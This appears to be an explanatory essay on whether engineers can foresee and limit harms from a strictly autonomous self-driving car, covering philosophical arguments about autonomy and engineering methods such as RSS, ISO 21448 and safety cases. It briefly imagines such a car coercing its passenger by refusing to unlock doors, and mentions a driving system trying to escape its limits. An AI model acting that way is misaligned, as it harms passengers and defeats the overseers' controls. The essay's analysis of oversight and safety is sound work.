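Large numbers of free choices also form stable patterns. Kant remarked in 1784 that people decide for themselves whether to marry, yet the annual tables of large countries show marriages following laws as constant as those of the weather. Motor insurers depend on the same regularity when they set premiums without knowing which customers will choose to drive drunk.

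This may help less with a car, because we predict what people will do from long experience with them and from being human ourselves. The engineers of the first strictly autonomous car would have no record of similar minds to consult. The regular behavior of large groups also depends on people making decisions more or less independently. If ten thousand cars ran copies of one mind, they might all reach the same new conclusion at the same time, and past accident rates would then be a poor guide to future ones.

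Bellaby also holds that an autonomous machine must be able to re-examine and rewrite even its most basic assumptions, including its ethical framework. Even if engineers knew such a car's values perfectly, those values might later change. But Bellaby's own example of an autonomous agent is the soldier, who can always refuse an order, and armies still plan campaigns around soldiers. To show that the machine would be harder to predict, he must also assume that reflection would take its values further from its makers' than it takes a soldier's from her commanders'. This may well be right, since soldiers share a body, a fear of death and usually an upbringing with the people who command them. But the difficulty would then come from the machine being so unlike people, and an equally unfamiliar machine without autonomy would pose it too.

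### Unpredictable systems without free will

A system can be unpredictable without having a will. One example is a rule that starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). The rule is deterministic, but a small error in the starting number roughly doubles, on average, at each step. Twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million, so someone who knows the starting number to one part in a million will lose track of the sequence after about twenty steps. She still knows that every later number will lie between 0 and 1 and, for almost any starting number, that about half of the later numbers will fall below 0.5 in the long run.

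Nobody can forecast a robotaxi's exact movements an hour ahead, even if its software is deterministic, because they depend on thousands of small events in the street. If it reaches a junction half a second later, it may meet a red light, a different queue and a cyclist it would not otherwise have encountered. The car's top speed and its usual behaviour at red lights are much easier to forecast.

*Unpredictability of AI* (2019) makes a similar distinction. We can typically predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing its intermediate steps, just as we can usually predict the outcome of a physical process without tracking its atoms. A beginner who plays a strong chess program can't guess its next move but can be fairly sure of losing. The paper concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, but that we can still make AI safer.

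*On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes a more pessimistic proposal. It compares capability and control to position and momentum in quantum physics, where more precision about one means less precision about the other. On this view, the more generally capable a system is, the less likely anyone is to predict or control it. If this is true, it applies equally to a highly capable machine with no goals of its own, so it gives no special support to a claim about autonomy. The comparison with physics is also loose, because capability and control have no agreed units in which to write an exact inequality like the one relating position and momentum. Driving also has clear exceptions. For example, a car that gets better at recognising pedestrians becomes more capable, and its behaviour at crossings becomes easier to predict.

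Trained driving software can surprise its engineers for ordinary reasons like these. Engineers can measure how often this happens by running experiments, but they could not learn it from knowing whether the car had free will.

### From unpredictable choices to unforeseen harms

Even if premise 2 is true and nobody can predict what a strictly autonomous car will choose, an engineer still knows that it weighs two tonnes, that it moves by accelerating, braking and steering, and that people walk, cycle and drive around it. From these facts she can list many kinds of harm before the car makes any choice. It might hit a pedestrian or a wall, trap its passenger, or block an ambulance. These harms are foreseeable because she knows their kind in advance. Premise 3 is mistaken because foreseeing a harm doesn't require foreseeing the decision that leads to it.

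She can also limit some harms without predicting anything. The energy of a moving car, which the car and whatever it hits have to absorb in a crash, is

E = ½mv²

where m is the car's mass and v its speed. Suppose she fits a device that holds the car to 30 km/h instead of 50 km/h. The mass stays the same, so the ratio of the two maximum energies is (30/50)² = 0.36. For a car of 2,000 kilograms, the maximum falls from about 193 kilojoules to about 69. The driver's intentions do not appear in the formula. A saint, a drunk and a machine with a mysterious free will would all be working under the same ceiling.

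The ceiling holds only if the driver cannot remove it. The device would have to be separate from the driving software, and it would have to use the brakes as well as the motor, because a car can gain speed downhill. The ceiling also limits only the energy that the car brings to a crash, not the energy of an oncoming lorry. Even at 30 km/h, a car can kill a pedestrian.

A lower speed also makes it easier to stop in time, although this benefit depends on the driver. Planetizen's *Macabre Ethical Dilemmas* describes a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van in a narrow street, so that a self-driving car must hit either her or an oncoming car. A slower car could have braked in time. Suppose, for illustration, that she appears 15 metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. From 30 km/h it stops after about 9 metres. From 50 km/h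 it hits her at about 32 km/h, which is faster than the capped car was ever travelling. A driver who chose not to brake would lose this benefit, but the ceiling on energy would remain.

Engineers could therefore foresee and limit much of the harm that a strictly autonomous car might do. A list of harms based on the physics of cars would still have gaps, because a car with its own ends might do harm in ways unrelated to collisions. It might refuse to unlock its doors until the passenger agreed to something, or park across a hospital entrance to get attention. An engineer could add these harms to the list once she had thought of them, but she can't be confident that the list is complete because she doesn't know what the car will want.

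### Whether a constrained car could still be autonomous

One half of premise 4 is that a car that engineers have constrained is no longer autonomous. Some definitions of autonomy make this true automatically. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) define full autonomy as the ability to develop one's own objectives without responsible human oversight. Under this definition, adding oversight to a fully autonomous system makes it less than fully autonomous. That doesn't show whether the system still has its own objectives, and Adewumi and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They recommend oversight because they think it would reduce the danger, which presupposes that people can constrain such systems to some extent.

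If autonomy means self-government, the effect of a constraint on autonomy depends on what it constrains. A speed limiter restricts how fast a driver can go, but she keeps her own reasons and aims and can still judge the limiter for herself. European law requires limiters on heavy lorries, and people don't generally think this deprives the drivers of free will. Similarly, a strictly autonomous car with a limiter could still aim to go faster, even though the limiter would prevent it from doing so.

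By contrast, a car seems to lose its self-government if engineers change its aims by deleting any value they dislike from its software every night. Each day it acts on reasons that somebody else has selected, and it can't reject them, because any objection it forms will be gone by the next day. Bellaby's worry is most convincing in this case, since he is concerned with a guarantee that the machine will *agree* with its makers. On his account, an autonomous agent decides free from undue influence, manipulation and coercion, and a guarantee of agreement would probably require one of these.

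But engineers can limit harm without agreement, just as a bank locks its vault without first checking that every customer is honest. Autonomy also doesn't require a mind that starts out empty. Bellaby allows that an autonomous machine could begin with basic principles from its makers, provided it can later examine and revise them. Engineers could give a car a strong initial aversion to hurting people, much as parents do with children, and add a limiter in case the aversion fades.

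### Hooker and Kim's case that autonomy guarantees ethics

Some philosophers reject the whole picture of autonomy as a danger to be fenced in. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argue that ethics is a constraint from within, so that a machine which ignored it would not be autonomous at all. They distinguish autonomy from independence, which is only freedom from human control. A merely independent household robot might cook its owner's cat for dinner. Their argument for thinking that an autonomous one would not has four steps:

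1. An action is autonomous only if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet in order to be coherent.
4. Therefore no autonomous action is unethical.

The argument's first step rests on the idea that an action has two explanations. Chemistry and biology completely explain a mosquito's bite, and it would be unreasonable to credit the insect with reasoning. A hiccup is similar. But when somebody holds her breath to stop the hiccups, we can explain this both by events in her brain and by her reasons, such as having heard that it works. The second explanation makes it an action, even though the first may be fully deterministic. Hooker and Kim admit that they do not fully defend this "dual standpoint", and they invite readers to accept it and see what follows.

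The step from coherence to ethics relies on the universality of reason. If certain reasons justify an action for me, they must justify it for anyone to whom they apply. Hooker and Kim derive a generalization principle from this, under which I must be able to rationally believe that my reasons are consistent with everyone who has the same reasons acting as I do. Somebody who lies whenever lying is convenient fails this test, because if everyone did so, nobody would believe the lies and they would stop being convenient.

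Hooker and Kim apply the test to a self-driving ambulance. Its designer wants it to use the siren for patients who are not in danger, because this saves time. If all ambulances did the same, other drivers would learn to ignore sirens, and using them would no longer save time. A crafty designer might instead write hundreds of narrow rules, each covering one pair of addresses at one hour of the day. All ambulances could follow any one of these rules without much effect on other drivers. Hooker and Kim reply that the test applies to the designer's real reason, which is to transport patients faster, and that this reason fails the test.

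If Hooker and Kim's argument works, strict autonomy should make engineers less worried. A truly autonomous car would have to produce a coherent reason for everything it did, so engineers could ask it for its plans and check them. Hooker and Kim regard a neural network's output as only a cause of a machine's behaviour and not a reason for it, so present learned driving software would not qualify as truly autonomous. They call building a truly autonomous machine an "extremely daunting challenge", perhaps achievable only in limited domains such as driving, and they don't claim that anyone should attempt it.

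An example from everyday traffic raises an objection to Hooker and Kim's claim that ethical principles are simply conditions of coherence. A woman late for work drives down an empty bus lane because it is faster. If every late driver did this, the lane would fill up, so her reason fails the generalization test and, on their account, cannot explain what she did. But her reason does explain it. She wanted to arrive sooner, saw that the lane was empty and counted on most people staying out of it. Her conduct may be unfair, but her plan is coherent even though it relies on other people behaving better than she does. Hooker and Kim could answer that reasons are universal by nature, so that she is in effect endorsing the full lane as well, but a thoroughly selfish driver would deny that.

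The philosopher Henry Sidgwick raised another difficulty about Kant in 1888. If free action is the same as moral action, people who do wrong are not acting freely, and it is unclear why anyone should blame them. Hooker and Kim likewise say that unethical behaviour is not an exercise of agency. They might reply that a wrongdoer is still an agent because she has the *capacity* for autonomous action, and that we blame her for failing to use it. But a car could also have that capacity, fail to use it, and run somebody over.

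Bellaby denies that true autonomy would make a machine's decisions ethically correct. Adewumi and colleagues group Kant's view with theories that require an autonomous agent to act from the right values, and they report the standard objection that it is unclear which values those are. Hooker and Kim would reply that their test is purely formal and favours nobody's values. But someone has to identify the real reason behind an action before applying the test, and Hooker and Kim concede that a neural network's lack of transparency could make this difficult.

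Even if Hooker and Kim's argument succeeds, an ethical car could still cause harm because of a faulty sensor or a false belief about what is behind a van. Engineers would also have to study how a car reasons and behaves to find out whether it was truly autonomous or merely independent. Neither the danger alleged in the incompatibility claim nor the safety Hooker and Kim argue for can be derived from the meaning of "autonomous", because a car that doesn't meet the definition can still be on the road.

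### Whether limiting a free car would wrong it

Even if engineers could foresee and limit the harms of a strictly autonomous car, they might have no right to. Harris denies that anyone could own a truly autonomous being. Selling a car that governed itself as people do would resemble selling a person, and his references include the 1833 act that abolished slavery in most of the British Empire. He adds that the ideas such beings developed might "limit or challenge the legitimacy" of strategies for managing them and keeping them safe.

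The point about ownership is persuasive as a conditional. If a being has whatever makes it wrong to own people, then it is wrong to own that being, whatever it is made of. A company that built a car with that quality would have something closer to an employee than a product. Sparrow notices a similar paradox about robot soldiers. Armies want them so that fewer people will die, but if the robots became full moral persons, their destruction would matter as much as a human soldier's death, and using them would defeat that purpose.

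Safety limits on a strictly autonomous car could still be legitimate. People own themselves, if anyone does, yet they have to pass driving tests, obey speed limits and hand over their licences when their eyesight fails. The classic justification for such rules, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), is that society may restrict a person against her will to prevent harm to others, and this doesn't depend on ownership. A strictly autonomous car would share the road with people who had never agreed to its risks, so Mill's principle would cover it too.

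Hooker and Kim's theory supports the same conclusion, with a qualification. They hold that coercion does not compromise anyone's autonomy if it prevents only unethical behaviour. On this view, a robot may seize your arm as you steal a phone, but it may not lock you in a closet to stop you cheating on your taxes, because that would also prevent all the innocent things you might do. A permanent cap of 30 km/h is somewhat like the closet, since it would also stop the car from hurrying along an empty road at night with a dying passenger. Hooker and Kim would accept the cap if the car had given informed consent to it as a condition of driving. Without consent, they would presumably favour a narrower limit, such as one that applied only in streets with people in them.

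*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) refines the idea of autonomy into a principle of joint autonomy, which is violated by adopting a plan that conflicts with the plans of a group of others, when their plans are consistent with one another. For example, residents of a street can all carry out their plans to walk to school, cross to the shop and cycle home. A car driving through at 100 km/h would disrupt those plans, so it would violate the residents' joint autonomy, and limiting its speed would protect that autonomy.

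These arguments justify limits that prevent harm to others, but not everything that owners now do to cars. A company may wipe a robotaxi's software to save on storage, retrain it to sell more rides, or scrap it when a cheaper model arrives. Doing this to a self-governing being would need a much stronger justification. Engineers could install the cap before switching the car on, when nobody exists yet to ask for consent, but creating a person to drive other people around seems wrong in itself. If so, that is a reason not to build the car, but it doesn't show that its engineers couldn't foresee what it might do.

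### What survives of the claim

Premise 2 is false as a general statement about free agents, since people are free agents and are often predictable. But a strictly autonomous car could still be harder to predict than a person, because engineers would know less about what an unfamiliar mind wanted. If the car could change its goals, their knowledge might also go out of date without warning. They would then do better to rely on limits that hold whatever the car chooses, such as the speed cap, than on predicting its choices.

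Restricting a car would end its autonomy only if the restrictions controlled its aims. Engineers therefore could not guarantee that an autonomous car would keep agreeing with them, but they could still limit its speed, where it drove and its access to its own controls. Whether these limits would hold against a clever driving system that tried to escape them is a question of engineering and security.

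The moral objection holds up best, but it restricts what engineers may do and does not affect what they can know. They would owe the car a justification for each limit, and protecting other people would often be one.

All these doubts concern a car that sets its own goals, and nobody has built one. People set a robotaxi's goals, and its engineers can take it apart, test it and study its likely failures before it carries passengers.

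## Engineering analysis: how harms are foreseen and limited before release

Before a company releases a self-driving car, its engineers try to list the ways it could hurt somebody, and they change the design to make each of these rarer or less severe. They use several methods because each tends to miss some kinds of harm. One everyday danger shows how the methods differ. A robotaxi is driving along a narrow street, and a pedestrian hidden from its sensors is about to walk out from behind a van stopped at the kerb.

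### Harm from broken parts and from working ones

In conventional hazard analysis, engineers take one of the car's functions, such as braking, and ask what would happen if it failed, came too late, was too weak or started by itself. They imagine each malfunction in different driving situations and rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in that situation, and how easily someone could still prevent the accident. The worse the ratings, the more strictly they have to design and test the parts involved. Carmakers follow this scheme under ISO 26262, the international standard for failures of electrical and electronic systems in cars.

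Suppose the robotaxi's brake controller loses power just as the pedestrian steps out. Engineers would rate this risk as very high because the injuries could be fatal, the car passes parked vehicles all day, and nobody is at the wheel to pull a handbrake. They would fit a second power supply and a second way of braking. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) points out that driverless cars need more reliable components in general, because no driver can switch off a faulty system.

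The robotaxi can also hit the pedestrian when nothing has failed. Its cameras and lidar cannot see through the van, and if the software drives at the speed limit, the car may arrive too fast to stop. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) classify this problem under nominal safety, meaning whether a car makes safe decisions when its hardware and software are free of errors. The three, who worked at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, observe that a car with perfectly reliable electronics can still crash into everything around it because of bad driving logic.

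A separate standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), deals with harm of this kind. It covers unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which are either gaps in the specification of what the car should do or limits on how well its electronics and software do it. Both can contribute to an accident at the van. The specification might require the car to obey the speed limit but leave out parked vans, and the camera software might take an extra half-second to pick out a dark coat against a dark van.

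### Known and unknown scenarios

Under ISO 21448, engineers classify scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone on the project knows about them. A pedestrian stepping out in front of a robotaxi that is passing the van at 50 km/h is a known hazardous scenario. If the engineers make the car pass at 15 km/h and confirm that it stops in time, the scenario becomes a known safe one. Unknown scenarios can also be safe or hazardous. ISO's draft of the standard labels the unknown hazardous ones "Area 3". Nobody can give a current example of one, because describing it makes it known.

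*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) describes the aim as enlarging the set of situations in which a car is known to be safe. Engineers do this by fixing known hazards and finding as many new ones as they can for a given amount of effort. They search accident records, drive test cars and run simulations with unusual combinations of traffic, weather and light.

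A precaution against a broad kind of harm can cover variants that nobody thought of. Suppose that after thousands of recorded passes by parked vans, a test car meets a delivery worker standing on a van's raised tail lift. Her feet are a metre above the road, and the perception software labels her as part of the vehicle. The engineers had foreseen a person emerging from behind a van, but not this case. If they had already made the car slow down beside every parked van, the worker would still have had some protection.

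Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the planned safety measures are in place. The ISO standard has separate clauses for evaluating the residual risk from known hazardous scenarios and from unknown ones. For known scenarios, engineers can estimate how often each occurs and how often the car fails in it. For unknown scenarios, they have only indirect evidence, such as how often they still encounter surprises in testing. If they found forty surprises in the first thousand hours of testing and one in the latest thousand, they have probably found most of the common hazards, but they have learned little about streets unlike the ones where they tested.

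### Tracing how the car is controlled

Accidents can also happen when parts that each work correctly interact badly. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed system-theoretic process analysis to look for such accidents. The method treats an accident as a failure to keep a system under control.

Engineers begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as a pedestrian's death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as the car moving too fast to stop where a person might appear. They then draw a diagram of everything that controls the car, showing the commands that go out and the information that comes back. For a robotaxi, the diagram would include the planning software and the brakes, but also the remote assistants, the staff who update the maps and the managers who decide which streets to serve. For every command, they ask how it could be unsafe. The command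 to slow down beside the van could go wrong in these ways:

| How the command is unsafe | What happens at the van |
|---|---|
| It does not come when needed | The car passes the van at 50 km/h |
| It comes when it does harm | The car brakes hard for a shadow under the van while a motorcycle is close behind |
| It comes too early or too late | The car slows only once the pedestrian is in the road |
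| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The car speeds up after the van although a second van stands just ahead |

Finally, the engineers look for reasons why each of these might occur. For example, the planning software may leave the speed at 50 km/h because the map marks the street as a no-parking zone. The city began allowing parking there last month, but the map team updates its data only every three months. The sensors, the software and the map team have all worked as specified, so a search for broken parts would find nothing. One remedy is to make the car slow down for any large stationary object at the kerb, whatever the map shows.

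The second row of the table shows why engineers cannot address hazards one at a time. In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander note that more sensitive detection software misses fewer objects but also brakes more often for "phantom" objects, which raises the risk of a collision. An engineer who looked only at missed pedestrians would keep increasing the sensitivity, and with it the risk from false braking.

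The analysis depends on what the diagram includes. If engineers leave out the map team, they will probably never ask what harm an outdated map could cause.

### Limits that work without a forecast

Engineers can reduce harm without knowing when or where a pedestrian will appear. The bluntest way is to restrict the car's operational design domain. If they can't make the car safe on streets lined with parked vans, they can exclude those streets. Burton and colleagues report that developers confine urban driverless cars to areas for which they have detailed maps and test data. These restrictions limit what the car can do.

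Where the car does pass parked vans, engineers can choose a speed from which it could always stop. Suppose a pedestrian could first become visible at a distance d in front of the car, which takes a time ρ to react and then slows at a rate b. From a speed v, it stops in time if

vρ + v²/(2b) ≤ d

Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = √(b²ρ² + 2bd) − bρ

With a reaction time of half a second and braking of 7 m/s², the car can stop within 10 metres from about 32 km/h, within 5 metres from 20 km/h and within 2 metres from 10 km/h. Engineers can limit its speed without knowing whether a pedestrian is there, as long as they know where one could appear.

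Koopman and colleagues remark that treating each parked car as certain to hide a child would cause gridlock around the clock. They suggest dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, each with its own limits, and having the car switch between them as the evidence changes. The chance of a child running out is low in the middle of the night and higher when children are nearby. If a ball rolls into the street, the car should assume that a child will follow and slow right down. They also suggest that a new system could start at under 20 km/h in many situations, because at that speed it can stop quickly and is less likely to kill a pedestrian. It could then go faster as engineers validate each situation.

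This makes the car usable, but a child may occasionally run out at two in the morning. The engineers foresaw this and accepted a small risk of hitting her. If the car hits a child, they cannot claim the harm was unforeseeable, though they may be able to argue that the risk was reasonable.

An independent emergency brake protects people from mistakes by the main driving software. It has its own sensor and a much simpler program, which brakes when an object is close and the gap is shrinking fast. If the main software and the emergency brake each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one in a million. But their misses are related when the van hides a pedestrian from both at once. A second detector helps most when at least one of the two can see the pedestrian, so the car still has to slow down beside the van.

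Stopping in a minimal risk condition is useful when the car cannot continue, because the software can begin to stop without fully diagnosing what has gone wrong. But Burton and colleagues warn that engineers have to specify what a Level 4 car should do even when it cannot reach a completely safe state, as might happen in a narrow tunnel.

Remote assistance is too slow to protect the pedestrian at the van. At 30 km/h the car covers more than eight metres a second, so it would reach her before an assistant had understood the scene. An assistant can help once the car has stopped, for example behind a van blocking the lane. But if the assistant tells the car to go round, it may drive towards somebody unloading on the other side. Engineers therefore need to analyse the assistant's commands as well as the software's.

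### A following distance with a proof

In some situations, engineers can prove mathematically that a car will not cause a collision, provided certain assumptions hold. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed the best-known method, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas for rules such as keeping a safe distance, not cutting in recklessly and being careful where visibility is poor.

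The formula for following another car describes a bad case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car is accelerating at that moment, keeps accelerating until its response time is over, and then brakes only moderately. The rear car needs to start with at least this gap:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the rear car's speed and u is the front car's. The rear car's response time is ρ, its greatest acceleration during that time is a, and the least braking it will then apply is b. The front car's hardest braking is B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is subtracted because the front car also moves forward while it stops. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

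Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s².

- **Before braking:** 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres, by which time the rear car has reached 21 m/s.
- **While braking:** 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.125 metres.
- **Front car's stopping distance:** 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.

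The required gap is 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres. The rear car covers that distance in roughly two seconds, so the gap is close to the two-second rule that many human drivers learn.

If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must make the RSS "proper response", which is to brake at the assumed rate or harder once its response time is over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that does this will never hit the car in front. They show that each dangerous period begins from a safe gap and ends without a collision, either when the gap is safe again or when the rear car has stopped. They extend the argument to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians. If every road user kept to the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no collisions.

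A company can use such a rule even if nobody fully understands its main driving software. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which a complex controller normally drives and a small monitor checks the RSS condition. When the condition fails, the monitor switches control to a simple program that carries out the proper response, then switches back once the gap is comfortably safe again. Because RSS treats every vehicle as a black box, the engineers don't have to know why the complex controller got too close.

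### How the guarantee fails

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the method replaces a question about the future with a condition a car can check now, which requires assumptions about what other vehicles will do. The proof applies only when those assumptions hold.

The cars can collide even when the software applies the formula correctly. Suppose the rear car in the example keeps exactly 40.375 metres behind the front car, but the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. The front car stops in 20 metres rather than 25, and the rear car hits it at about 23 km/h. If the front car brakes as expected but the rear car's brakes are worn and manage only 3 m/s², the impact is at about 38 km/h.

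If engineers assumed that the front car might stop instantly, the gap would have to be 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that every car would then have to treat the one ahead as if it were already standing still, which would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They want regulators to set reasonable values for such assumptions. In doing so, a regulator would be deciding how much residual risk to accept in return for usable roads.

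Koopman and colleagues studied these assumptions with support from Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time. They list many reasons a car may brake differently than expected, including overheated brakes, a puddle, low tread, a downhill slope and a tight bend, which uses up grip that the tyres need for stopping. Two cars can also have different grip on the same road. In snow, for example, the front car may be in a cleared track while the rear car, slightly to one side, is on ice. For two cars at 25 m/s, they calculated required gaps from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how well each could brake. A single gap long enough to be safe in every condition would be impractically long on a dry summer day.

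Koopman and colleagues also found a flaw in the formula itself. It compares where the cars come to rest, which works when the front car can brake harder than the rear one but can fail when the rear car brakes harder. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the front car brakes at 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s². The original formula gives a required gap of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of the front car's final position. But the rear car gains almost 1.9 metres on the front car during its response time and the first moments of braking, so it would hit the front car if the gap were any smaller than that. They added a term to cover this.

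Other researchers have formally checked parts of the theory. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other in one lane, where both must brake. Such work can rule out mistakes in the mathematics, but it can't show that a particular car's brakes deliver 4 m/s² or that its sensors measure the gap correctly.

RSS also guarantees less than people might expect from the word "safety". Its goal is only that a car should never *cause* an accident, because a car with traffic on all sides cannot stop others from driving into it. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light beside a crossing, the RSS rules allow the car to approach at normal speed, and the car is not responsible if she steps out too late for it to stop. That harm is foreseeable, because people do step out against red lights. Menon and Alexander cite the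 RSS paper when they warn that self-interest could lead developers to choose a car's behaviour to reduce their own culpability. To limit harm, a company would have to slow the car for some pedestrians whom RSS allows it to pass at normal speed.

### The semantic gap

Every method so far requires engineers to write down what the car should do. Burton and colleagues argue that engineers cannot do this completely, and they call the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states the "semantic gap". For example, people want the robotaxi to pass parked vans with care, but the specification may only limit its speed to 20 km/h within two metres of a stationary vehicle. The car would then slow down needlessly for an empty van behind a fence, while the rule wouldn't require it to slow down for a pedestrian hidden by a hedge.

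Burton and colleagues trace the gap to three causes. City streets are too varied and changeable to describe in full. The system is complex and hard to predict. And the car has taken over decisions that used to depend on a driver's judgement, including ethical and legal judgements. For example, a human driver will cross a solid white line to get round an obstacle, and other drivers expect her to. A self-driving car that never crossed the line would block the road and might be hit from behind, but it is difficult to write an exact rule for when crossing is acceptable.

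Engineers can train driving software on examples of careful driving instead of defining care. Burton and colleagues argue that this replaces the difficulty of defining care with the difficulty of demonstrating that the software learned what the engineers intended. In their example, the software gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. In the next video frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives a 26% probability of a pedestrian and a 67% probability of a road sign. The change did not come from a line in the specification that engineers could correct.

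Developers can narrow the gap by restricting the car to simpler streets, giving learned software smaller tasks that are checked separately, and keeping a person in charge or having the car stop when the situation is unclear. Each measure makes the car less useful or more expensive. Burton and colleagues expect companies to relax the restrictions gradually as they collect evidence, so developers will continue specifying the car's behaviour after release.

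The semantic gap limits complete specification more than foresight. An engineer who can't fully define careful driving can still limit the car's speed when it passes a van. The gap causes the most harm where nobody has recognised that a decision needs care.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

Engineers usually bring all this evidence together in a safety case before they decide whether to release the car. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* traces the spread of safety cases partly to disasters. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry led Britain's offshore industry to adopt them. ISO 26262 also requires a safety case.

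A safety case has a top-level claim, such as "this robotaxi is acceptably safe in this part of the city". Narrower claims support it, and test results or analyses support those. One narrower claim might be that the car limits the risk of hitting pedestrians hidden behind parked vehicles. This would depend on further claims that the car recognises parked vehicles, that it slows to a suitable speed and that its brakes stop it within the calculated distance. A critic can challenge any link in this argument. For example, she might accept the braking results but point out that all the tests took place on dry roads.

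*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) found that most existing standards contained little about autonomy or uncertainty. That year, the American standards organisation UL published UL 4600, a standard for vehicles without a human driver. It requires the company to argue that its vehicle is acceptably safe, rather than to meet a set braking distance or number of test miles. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes that the company must address in that argument. It also requires an independent assessment, and measurements after release that would reveal if a claim in the argument had stopped being true.

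Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, has published the framework of its safety case, which claims that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five supporting claims are that the vehicle is proficient in normal driving, fails safely, keeps improving, is resilient against misuse and unavoidable events, and comes from a trustworthy company. In 2025 Aurora announced that it had completed the case for its route between Dallas and Houston, and it began driverless deliveries there. Restricting the case to one route gave the engineers fewer roads and situations to analyse. Most of the supporting evidence is not public, so outsiders can judge whether the claims are sensible but not how well the evidence supports them.

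A safety case can also mislead the people who write it, because they are collecting reasons for a conclusion they want to reach. A British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board, although the fleet had a safety case. In his official review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the case had missed serious dangers, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was already safe. A score like PlusAI's 93.4% readiness does not protect against this, because one false claim among the finished ones could matter more than all the unfinished ones.

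### Who bears the remaining risk

The overall level of residual risk doesn't show who is exposed to it. Menon and Alexander point out that several designs can reduce total risk as far as is reasonably practicable, the usual standard in Britain, yet distribute the remaining risk differently. A robotaxi that brakes readily beside vans protects pedestrians but exposes its passengers to more rear-end collisions.

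Menon and Alexander draw on earlier work that describes different policies for distributing safety improvements. Suppose passengers face 6 units of risk and pedestrians 10. One redesign reduces both by 3 units, to 3 and 7. Another brings both down to 5. The total is 10 either way, so calculating overall risk cannot settle the choice. It depends on whether the two groups deserve equal improvements, as in the first redesign, or equal safety, as in the second. They add that risks of the same size can differ in who is exposed, how near and how soon the harm occurs, and what causes it.

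Menon and Alexander propose that developers write an ethics assurance case alongside the safety case. The developers would state the ethical principles behind the car's behaviour, show that these principles suit the place where it will drive, and turn them into testable design requirements. After release, they would watch for new behaviour that conflicts with the principles and revise the requirements if they found any. Serious concerns about the developers' professional conduct could halt the project at the start. Menon and Alexander also think that a company that puts its passengers' safety ahead of pedestrians' is obliged to tell both groups.

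Disclosure is less useful to pedestrians than to passengers. A passenger who dislikes the company's choice can take another taxi, but a pedestrian can't easily avoid the cars. Menon and Alexander deliberately leave open which ethical principles a developer should adopt, so a company could complete the case by fully documenting an unfair choice. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* sets a stricter test, under which a system is acceptable only if none of the groups it affects could reasonably object to its use. Its example is a hypothetical robotaxi service, and Menon and Alexander left a case study to future work, so neither proposal shows how much it would change a real company's design.

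### What testing before release cannot establish

None of these methods can prove that the list of hazards is complete. Menon and Alexander think the list is relatively likely to be incomplete in the early years of driverless cars, because engineers lack historical data and established good practice. Test driving can reveal missing hazards, but rare ones may take an impractical number of miles to appear.

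Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate how much test driving it would take to show that a driverless car is safe enough. They put the risk of a fatal accident in human driving at about one in a million per hour. A driverless car with the same risk would have about a 37% chance of completing a million hours of testing without a fatal accident, so a clean record would not distinguish it from a car that never crashes. They want driverless cars to be a thousand times safer than human drivers. Testing that directly would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. They add that the count would have to start again whenever engineers changed the planning software, since even a small change might introduce a new fault. This is a strict standard, because most of the earlier evidence usually remains relevant after a minor change, but engineers may not know in advance which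 changes are minor.

Engineers can use simulation to cover the miles that testing requires, but the results remain uncertain. A simulator that accurately predicts how one version of the software will perform may be wrong about the next. If the new version occasionally makes an odd movement that confuses human drivers, the resulting crashes will not appear in the simulation unless somebody has already modelled how people react to that movement.

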